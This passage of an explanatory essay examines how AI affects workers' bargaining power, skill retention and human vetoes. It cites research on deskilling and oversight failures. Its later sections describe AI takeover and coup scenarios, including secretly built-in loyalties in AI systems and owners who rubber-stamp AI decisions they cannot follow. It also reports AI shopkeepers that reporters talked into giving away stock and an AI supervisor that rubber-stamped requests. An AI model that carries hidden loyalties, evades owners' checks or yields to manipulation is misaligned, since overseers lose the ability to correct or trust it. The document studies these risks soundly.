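Open-weight models limit this dependence because a developer cannot remotely switch off a copy that runs on the customer's own computers. Even a firm that never uses an open model benefits if it could credibly switch to one. The protection is weaker where closed models are much better at the work. Vincent and colleagues add that profiting from open models still takes capital, so a small firm may just end up depending on a company that rents out computers instead of on a model developer.

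Experienced staff also protect the firm. In the example, keeping them lowers the model's price from 50 to 35, even if the model does all the work. The 15 saved would not cover their wages of 60, but it might pay for a few people who could keep the most important work going and retrain a replacement. Those employees would have some leverage because the firm would need them as an alternative to its supplier.

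## Whether firms still need people to renew and check what the model knows

A firm's experienced staff can stand in for a rented model only while they still know how to do the work. The firm may also need them to notice when the model's knowledge is out of date and to supply current knowledge. Workers could recover some leverage this way, but only if the firm cannot get the same help elsewhere.

### How quickly a copy ages

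Products, rules and customers change, so a model trained on last year's records gradually becomes a worse substitute for the people who made those records. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 software developers, 75.9 percent said they had received confident but outdated answers from AI tools. That figure counts anyone who had received even one such answer, so it does not measure how often the tools give them.

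Suppose again that a technician and her firm produce 100 together, that she has no other job offer, and that a newly trained model gives the firm a fallback of 60. She gets 20, down from 50 before the model. As the machines change, she updates her knowledge but the model becomes outdated, so the firm's fallback shrinks each year.

| Value the model loses each year | Firm's fallback after one year | Her pay after one year | Firm's fallback after three years | Her pay after three years |
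|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 23 | 44 | 28 |
| 20% | 48 | 26 | 31 | 35 |
| 50% | 30 | 35 | 8 | 46 |

When change is fast, the technician regains most of her old pay within three years unless the firm updates the model. If software records her repairs as she makes them, the firm can update the model without negotiating with her. It has to bargain when the change needs explaining, or when it has dismissed its technicians and nobody is producing new records.

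An expert can charge for an update only if few other people could provide it. In the bottom row, an update after one year would cut the technician's pay from 35 to 20, so she would want at least 15 a year to provide it. The firm would gain only 15 a year from her position, so there would be no surplus to split. If the model also served nine other plants with technicians in her situation, the firm would gain 150 a year and could pay her well over 15. But if a technician at another plant also understood the change, the firm could buy the update from him, and her pay would fall whether or not she helped.

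A firm can avoid the bargain where a model can learn from results. A bakery chain finds out every evening how much bread it should have baked, whether a person or a model placed the order. This works best when results are quick, frequent and easy to measure, and mistakes do little harm. A model can't safely learn which cracks in a bridge matter by waiting to see which bridges fall. Results can also show that an old answer has stopped working without showing a better one. And people still have to choose which results count as good, since a customer support model rewarded only for short chats might learn to end them without solving the customer's problem.

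### How experts train their successors

Firms that depend on experts to update their models need new experts when the current ones retire. In law, finance and medicine, novices learn alongside experienced people in exchange for doing routine work. Firms hesitate to pay for training in general skills because a rival can hire the trained worker, a problem Gary Becker identified. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* describes how law firms get around this by billing clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which can recover the cost of training her before she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for her training, and she may lose some of the practice.

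Experts also have a reason to teach slowly, because once a novice knows everything, the expert has nothing left to keep him there. In the theory in *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), the expert first gives the novice, without requiring work in return, just enough knowledge to produce 1/*e* of the efficient output, or about 37 percent. The novice works in exchange for the rest. In a 2013 version of the paper, the value of the novice's knowledge then grows at the rate at which both discount the future. This implies about ten years of training at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and about twenty at 5 percent.

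Workers who withhold know-how from a model have much the same motive. But a novice works in exchange for each step, while a firm that already records its expert gets each step without giving anything in return.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) examines when apprenticeships survive AI by comparing what a fully trained person can produce with AI's help to what the AI can produce alone. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.7, apprenticeships are at least as profitable as before. A graduate who produces 90 with an AI that could produce 30 alone has a ratio of 3, which is above the threshold. If the AI could produce 45 alone, the ratio would be 2. The expert would then have less knowledge left to sell, training would get shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

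### Why firms may automate too much junior work

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) studies how automating novices' work affects a whole economy. In his theory, each novice works for one expert and later reaches that expert's level of skill. Contracts cannot fully cover this exchange because outsiders cannot verify that an expert has passed on insights she cannot fully put into words. Lenders cannot repossess those insights, so novices without savings cannot borrow to pay for a place with a leading expert, and the most they can offer is unpaid work.

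This gives the best experts a reason to automate too much. Suppose a machine would earn a leading lawyer 10 more than an unpaid novice would, and that learning from her instead of a weaker lawyer would raise the novice's future income by 40 in today's money. The novice would pay more than 10 to work for her, but he has no money. She buys the machine, which leaves the two of them 30 worse off in total. The novice takes a job with the weaker lawyer, learns less, and later has less to teach. This can happen even if junior employment doesn't fall.

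In Ide's numerical example, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output jumps at first but then grows by about 10 percent instead of 30 percent per period.

| Periods since the automation | Output compared with no further automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
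| 4 | 16% lower |

If a period is ten years, as the discount rate suggests, annual growth falls from about 2.7 to 0.9 percent. These figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the loss in any real economy. Automation could also raise growth if it saves experts enough supervision time to take on more projects and more novices. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does not harm their training.

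Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms, with no effect on senior employment. Their research does not track whether the displaced juniors ended up with weaker mentors. Ide's baseline theory assumes that expertise spreads only between people who work together, but the support tool in *Generative AI at Work* appears to have passed some expertise from top agents to novices. If models could do the same in harder jobs, leading experts would no longer limit how fast skills spread, but they would also be easier to replace.

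*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, assumes instead that juniors learn from the tasks they perform, whoever their mentor is. In its model, experienced managers use their skill, together with technology, to keep adding new tasks. The economy can then settle into one of two patterns. In one, juniors have plenty to do and learn quickly, so there are more skilled managers to create work for the next juniors. In the other, firms automate most junior work, few people become skilled managers, and less new work appears.

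Cheaper AI improves the first pattern and worsens the second. In the extreme case, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap", firms automate all entry-level work and on-the-job learning stops. Profits are about the same in both patterns, so workers bear almost all of the loss. No single firm has much reason to prevent the trap, because many of the juniors it trained would later manage other firms. Loans for novices would help in Ide's theory but would not solve this problem, because one junior's payment cannot change how much work a whole industry leaves for people to learn from.

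Afrouzi and colleagues would tax the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize spending on new ones at the same rate. A general tax on AI could backfire by making new tasks more expensive to create. Their results depend on junior work teaching people a great deal. If it teaches them little, the theory has only one outcome and no trap.

### What people can still do without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of learning on the job. They had 52 mostly junior software developers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, or collection of ready-made code. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Anthropic, which published the trial, reports that this group averaged 50 percent on a quiz shortly afterward, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand.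 The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could have been chance.

Scores varied widely with how the developers used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, nearly as much as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

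Larger trials have found similar losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on an exam without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, some with an AI assistant that the researchers removed without warning. Those who had used it did worse on the next problems and gave up more easily.

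AI can also speed up learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a study session gained about a quarter more than those without it, on a test taken without AI. Some of the advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the gains were concentrated among students who asked for explanations, while those who had AI write text for them lost their gains once they had to work without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found that some benefits carried over after participants lost access, though participants answered questions only about the task they had just completed.

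Workers under pressure to finish quickly seem more likely to ask for answers than for explanations. Their employer may not notice what they fail to learn, because their output looks good while they are using the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's results with AI systematically overstated what they could do without it soon afterward.

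These experiments mostly concern people learning something new. The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but changes in patients or the time of year might explain part of it.

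A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

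| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, in months when they also used it | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change in the Norwegian trial was the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used AI. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using it, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting change. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using it. If so, a hospital's doctors could take over when a system fails, but might miss more at first.

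### Scarcer experts and a less capable workforce

If fewer people learn a job well, those who already know it become harder to replace. The technician in the fast-changing plant can regain most of her pay if she is the only person who understands the new machines, but not if the firm can easily hire another. A firm that stops training juniors may therefore have to pay its remaining experts more each time one retires. It also has more reason to record what they know.

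The rest of the workforce can lose leverage at the same time. The support center that rented a model for 35 a month had staff who could do all the work without it. Suppose it still pays them 60 in total, but they have grown used to the model and can no longer bring in 100 on their own.

| Share of the work the staff can do without the model | What the center would keep without its supplier | Price of the model |
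|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 35 |
| 80% | 20 | 45 |
| 70% | 10 | 50 |

When the staff retain 70 percent of their original skill, the center pays as much for the model as it would if they had left. They can no longer credibly offer to keep the business running without the model, so the center can't use them as an alternative when it bargains over the price.

Skill also determines whether a manager takes a worker's objections seriously. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 1,000 answers wrong, and the employee checking its work rejects 60. If 40 of those are wrong, she is right two times out of three. If she has lost her skill and only 10 are wrong, she is right one time in six, and her manager will probably start to overrule her. He might do so even if she has the formal right to reject answers.

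Developers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) said AI helped them learn unfamiliar code faster, but also that they were moving from writing code to supervising it. Supervising code requires the debugging skills that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, about half of the developers with at least eight years' experience read every line of AI-written code thoroughly, compared with 10 to 13 percent of those with less. Careful readers also reported accepting faulty code less often. The more experienced developers may read more carefully because they learned to program before AI could do it for them, in which case today's juniors will not necessarily catch up as they get older. The survey cannot separate this explanation from the effect of experience itself, or from careless developers leaving the profession.

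A firm could preserve its staff's skills by having them regularly work without the model, but it would lose output on those days. The practice would also keep its workers in a stronger bargaining position. For the support center, fully skilled staff reduce the price of the model by 15 a month, so regular practice would be worth at most that much as protection against its supplier. The practice would be worth more if the staff also caught expensive mistakes.

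## What happens to human vetoes when AI does most of the work

An employee who can catch a model's mistakes can also refuse to go along with a decision she thinks is wrong. Organizations have official veto points, such as a board vote or a safety engineer's signature, where a decision cannot proceed unless a particular person or group agrees. They also have many unofficial ones, because an order has no effect until somebody carries it out.

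An engineer who objects to a project can refuse to build it, or work so slowly that the plan lapses. She can resign and take her knowledge with her, or warn a regulator or a journalist. Often she doesn't have to do any of this, because a manager who needs her cooperation has to persuade her, and may drop a plan that he would be embarrassed to explain. Nobody keeps a record of these dropped plans, so the disputes that reach the newspapers probably understate how much staff restrain their employers. Staff can also use this influence badly, as when police officers refuse to testify against a violent colleague.

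### Two protests at Google

In 2018, Google employees changed a company decision by refusing to support Google's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and around a dozen resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed to compete for more sensitive military contracts. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the Maven contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

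A later protest at Google failed. Google and Amazon share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024, employees who objected to the contract held sit-ins at two Google offices. Google fired 28 people almost immediately, and about 50 in all according to the organizers. It kept the contract, and the next year it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

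Google had more to lose by refusing the protesters' demands in 2018 than in 2024. Maven was a small contract, and it depended on AI specialists competitors were eager to hire. Nimbus was worth far more, few of the protesters could have disrupted it by quitting, and Google's parent company had announced 12,000 job cuts the year before. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, and the sit-ins also gave Google a disciplinary reason to fire people.

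Even the successful protest determined only what Google would do, not whether the military got the system, because the Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors. A refusal restrains an organization only if it cannot easily get the work done another way. Google could not have handed the objectors' work to an AI in either dispute. A company that could do so would have less reason to give in, even to 4,000 people.

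### The argument that AI removes this restraint

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
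3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company that no longer needs workers can, for example, spend its profits on lobbying against laws that would protect them.
6. If these losses add up, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

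Once AI does the work, people would lose staff vetoes, among other things. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments rely on officials who apply the law with some discretion, and on soldiers and police who can refuse orders. In business, unions would lose leverage, and an industry that many people consider harmful could easily find competent AI workers. Owners who wanted to keep people in charge might be unable to, because a firm that insisted on close human oversight could fall behind competitors that did not.

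*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how this could happen in a large company. The company stops hiring entry-level staff because AI does their work more cheaply. It later lays off junior employees, perhaps during a recession, and then managers. Eventually only the top executives are left, and in a few firms the board replaces them too. Each round removes people who might have resisted the next, and usually spares those who ordered it. Drago and Laine call the final stage speculative. They also expect regulation, unions and skeptical investors to slow the process, and think local knowledge and long-term planning might keep human chief executives in their jobs.

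Their broader claim is that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those organizations' hold on power. They compare a future economy run by AI to oil-dependent countries, whose governments depend less on taxpayers. The evidence from those countries is mixed. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

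A government can therefore invest in people whose work it hardly needs. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference largely to how much rulers feared for their survival. If they are right, the analogy depends on whether AI would also protect rulers from revolt. Drago and Laine expect it would, because AI could replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as the economy.

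People who seize power illegally have always needed others to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, identifies three ways AI could make such refusals matter less. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people later rely on, including military ones. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

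None of these works shows that people will lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* is strongest in explaining why human work has restrained institutions, and weaker on how much influence people would lose, because laws and property rights would remain when jobs disappeared. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been rapid so far, but it is less certain that organizations will hand over authority as quickly as the technology allows.

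### Who gains the power that staff lose

Warnings about AI and power often combine three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would have to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Owners gain power over staff | The firm loses little when staff refuse, because AI can do their work | Bargaining theory, and indirect evidence from pay and from factories and trucking |
| A few leaders gain power over everyone else | They control AI that will do what officials, soldiers or employees might refuse to do | Mostly historical comparisons |
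| AI systems gain power over owners | Owners cannot check, replace or switch off the systems they depend on | Mostly argument |

An owner can gain power over her staff without either of the other changes taking place. If a support center replaces its agents with a model, its owner no longer needs their cooperation, but she still has to obey the law, satisfy her customers and pay her supplier.

The other two claims partly conflict. Leaders can use AI against everyone else only if it obeys them, while AI systems are most likely to gain power over their owners if they don't reliably obey them. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk to owners but can increase the risk of a few owners dominating everyone else.

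Kulveit and colleagues worry most that power could pass to AI systems, whether or not the systems seek it. Suppose a company's AI chooses suppliers, sets prices and plans investments. The owner can reject any decision, but she can't follow the AI's reasoning, and the company lost money the last few times she overruled it, so she may start to approve everything. The AI would then run the company even if it were trying to do exactly what she wants, and if it weren't, she would be slow to notice.

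### What a veto rests on

Copying a person's know-how affects her veto only if the veto rests on what she knows. Many do not.

| What supports the veto | Example | What happens when a model learns the job | What can make the veto useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An engineer whose manager cannot confidently overrule her | It weakens, because the manager can ask the model | She loses the skill to judge |
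| Legal duty | A physician or auditor who must sign | It lasts until lawmakers change the rule | She has too many cases to read, or someone else will sign |
| Ownership or a board seat | A shareholder or an employee director | It lasts | The other side has more votes or controls the information |
| Control of accounts or shutdown | A bank signatory, a system administrator or an AI supplier | It lasts, and may grow | The organization cannot operate with the system off |

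An engineer whose veto rests on knowledge has real but not formal authority, so she can lose it once her manager has a better source of advice. A legal duty does not depend on whether the person is still the best judge. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include those used for hiring, promotion and dismissal, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

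The EU postponed these rules in an amendment that came into force in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 will usually require that someone be able to intervene, not that a person approve each decision, and the employer will decide who that is. An exception is certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

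A requirement that a professional sign off on work protects the profession better than it protects any individual member. If a clinic needs a physician's signature on reports that an AI drafts, and one physician refuses, another can sign. Her refusal gives her little leverage unless license holders are scarce or her colleagues refuse too. The works council's right to withhold consent to monitoring is stronger in this respect, because the employer cannot take its request to a different council.

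Employees can also get a formal say through seats on the board, a system called codetermination. In Germany, workers elect half the supervisory board in companies with more than 2,000 employees, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Workers elect a third of the board in companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees. Smaller stock corporations also had to give workers a third of the seats until a 1994 reform exempted those founded after that August. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change.

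Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that the older corporations, which had worker directors, did not pay comparable workers more. These corporations also had more capital and outsourced less of their work. If worker directors had used their seats to claim a larger share of profits, wages should have been higher, and owners might have invested less. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review by Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer, found that board seats in several European countries had little or no effect on most outcomes for workers. One reason is that worker directors are usually in the minority.

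Board seats would therefore probably not replace the bargaining power that workers lose to a trained model. But they do give workers early information and a chance to argue, and the result on outsourcing suggests that they may affect decisions about who does the work. Although the seats do not depend on the directors' knowledge, they could depend on the size of the workforce. A German company that automated until it had 400 employees would generally fall below the threshold for having worker directors.

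People who control accounts, passwords or computers can stop an organization even if they know little about its work. Governments can also use such controls. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using its two most capable models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled the models for every customer. A company that depended on either model would have lost it, whatever its board wanted. But managers may hesitate to shut off an AI system their organization can't operate without, even when they should.

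### How a veto becomes a formality

A person with a formal veto needs time to examine each decision. A reviewer who works eight hours a day has 12 minutes per decision if colleagues send her 40 a day, but only about 14 seconds if an AI sends her 2,000.

Human reviewers sometimes spend very little time on each decision. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors were licensed and could approve any of the requests, but nobody can review a medical claim in a second. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster.

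Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
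| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Overseers who have lost their skills, or never acquired them, would presumably do worse.

Finally, workers need to be realistically able to say no. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Some said they lacked time or feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Rejecting an AI's plan is even harder if nobody is left who can draw up another.

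People can oversee automated decisions well when they have other information about the case. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they did not know about the fault. They had spoken to the callers and could look up a family's history, so they had grounds for disagreeing with a score.

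*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that a nominal overseer can make a flawed system look safe. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system.

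The reviewer with 2,000 decisions a day might do more good by studying 40 of them, chosen at random, for 12 minutes each. If 5 percent of decisions are wrong, she has an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), provided she recognizes mistakes. Sampling doesn't protect the people affected by the other 1,960 decisions that day, and it helps only if she can stop the whole system when she finds too many errors. Stopping the system is a bigger decision than rejecting one case, and her employer may be less willing to leave it to her.

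### AI-run organizations so far

AI-run organizations, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most routine decisions, are still small experiments. In one trial, Project Vend, a Claude model ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost and agreed to too many discounts.

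Anthropic reported that December that newer models and better tools had largely ended the losses in a second phase. It had also added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper, but the chief executive approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them. AI supervisors can be rubber stamps too, especially if they run on much the same model as the systems they supervise and share their weaknesses. Pirate Wires recalls that Andon Labs also set up a similar vending machine at *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

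Andon Labs then gave AI systems larger businesses to run. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened on April 1, 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna had not made one by August, and Slashdot reported in September that the shop was still losing money. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs also opened an AI-run cafe in Stockholm, where the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

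| Business | What the AI decided | What people still decided or did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, 2025 | Stock, prices and replies to customers | Provided the money, filled the shelves and could end the trial |
| Andon Market, 2026 | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours and hiring | Signed the lease, employed the staff, and prompted, reviewed and carried out a dismissal |
| Stockholm cafe, 2026 | Supplies and hiring | Prepared the food and corrected orders that made no sense |

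The first dismissal at Andon Market suggests that humans still make some decisions in these businesses, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes them as having zero human "decision-makers". An employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and for months it issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

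Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer, and it guarantees the workers' pay. The company says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, but Fortune notes that it added "For now." Employment law and the owner's policy therefore protect the workers, who have little leverage of their own over an owner that is running an experiment and can afford to lose money.

At the Stockholm cafe, the staff's knowledge still mattered. Willison (2026) reports that the cafe's AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It suggested using the high-speed oven, until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas could correct Mona because only they could see the kitchen, but describing the kitchen in Mona's instructions would remove much of that advantage.

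These trials probably understate what an AI-run organization could do by late 2026, since none of them used the best models available then. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of benchmark tasks, often because agents lost information when handing work over or did not check it properly. Newer systems do better, but no large company has yet shown that it can run without human decision-makers.

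### Why responsibility stays with people

A company can hand a task to a model more easily than it can hand off responsibility for the result. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

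Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that responsibility can stay in one place while the work moves elsewhere. In their theory, this depends on how much it costs to check the output and whether a contract can shift responsibility for it. A company can buy automated data entry from anyone, because mistakes are easy to spot and a supplier can agree to pay for them. But someone has to defend an audit opinion later, with evidence, and can't just blame a software supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to keep control of the evidence, review and signature in such cases, even if AI does most of the audit.

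Hydari and Muzaffar also describe "rule debt", the backlog that builds up when companies put rules into instructions for AI agents instead of their official systems. These rules may have no owner, no record of changes and nobody who checks whether the agents still follow them. The attendance policy at Andon Market illustrates the problem. Someone eventually has to find these rules, test them and reconcile them with official policy, which creates work for people who understand both the business and the agents.

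Responsibility gives people leverage if they can refuse it. An auditor who will not sign until she has seen the evidence can hold up a deal, even if a model did the calculations. Responsibility is only a burden to someone who takes the blame but cannot influence the outcome. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

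Companies may also find cheaper substitutes for human responsibility. An insurer might cover an AI's mistakes for less than a team of reviewers would cost, or lawmakers might accept an automated audit in place of a signature. Hydari and Muzaffar's theory explains why responsibility is hard to shift away from people today, but it does not guarantee that the law will keep it with them.

### How quickly institutions can change

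Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can adapt. Better models alone do not speed up a clinical trial, for example, because the trial must also satisfy safety rules and follow patients for years. Two of them made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and predicted that controlling AI systems would become a growing part of human work. That would leave more people at veto points than Drago and Laine expect.

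If Kapoor and colleagues are right, workers and lawmakers have time to decide which vetoes to protect, and companies would need to keep experienced people for longer. However, a slow change can still leave staff with little leverage. Kapoor and colleagues also do not want to preserve every existing restraint. They criticize bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. Some reforms would remove vetoes that now protect particular workers.

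New companies could also avoid the resistance that slows automation in existing ones. Imas and colleagues distinguish gradual job losses, when AI replaces workers inside existing firms, from potentially sudden ones, when firms made up of AI systems outcompete human firms. The partners of an accounting firm might successfully resist automation for years, then lose their clients to a competitor that never had partners. Their veto would not protect them, even though nobody had overruled it. A licensing law would protect them better because it would also bind the new competitor.

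### Could a model refuse in place of staff?

Some developers want their models to provide part of the restraint that human staff provide now. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models notes that people who seized power illegitimately needed many soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate. It asks Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as a soldier or employee might, even if Anthropic makes the request.

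Replacing a group of officials with copies of one model can change the chance that anyone refuses to carry out an illegal plan. Suppose the plan needs 20 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one refuses is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 20 copies of one model do the work instead, with the same 5 percent chance of refusing, and all respond alike, the chance is 5 percent. If the developer has trained the model to refuse such requests 99 percent of the time, the plan is much less likely to succeed than with human officials. Refusal then depends on that one piece of training, and on whether the model can detect the illegal plan from the small part it sees.

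The people who control the model can also change how it responds. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026 (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task it could complete only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's constitution similarly does not allow Claude to resist legitimate efforts to correct it or shut it down, though Claude may object and decline to take part.

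There are good reasons for such limits, since a model that resisted correction could do great harm if its judgment were wrong. But they mean a model can refuse only until the people who control it retrain or replace it. Its refusals therefore constrain customers, who usually cannot retrain it, more than they constrain the developer. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has more control than a customer who rents one. Governments may have power over all of them, as Anthropic's customers discovered when they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

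To limit the developer's power, Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought propose that developers publish rules against helping with coups, apply them to their own staff and leaders, and let outsiders test models for hidden loyalties. These measures would make it harder for one person to change a model's behavior unnoticed. But they work only if enough people inside and outside the company can inspect the training and object to it, so they rely on some of the human vetoes that the models would replace.

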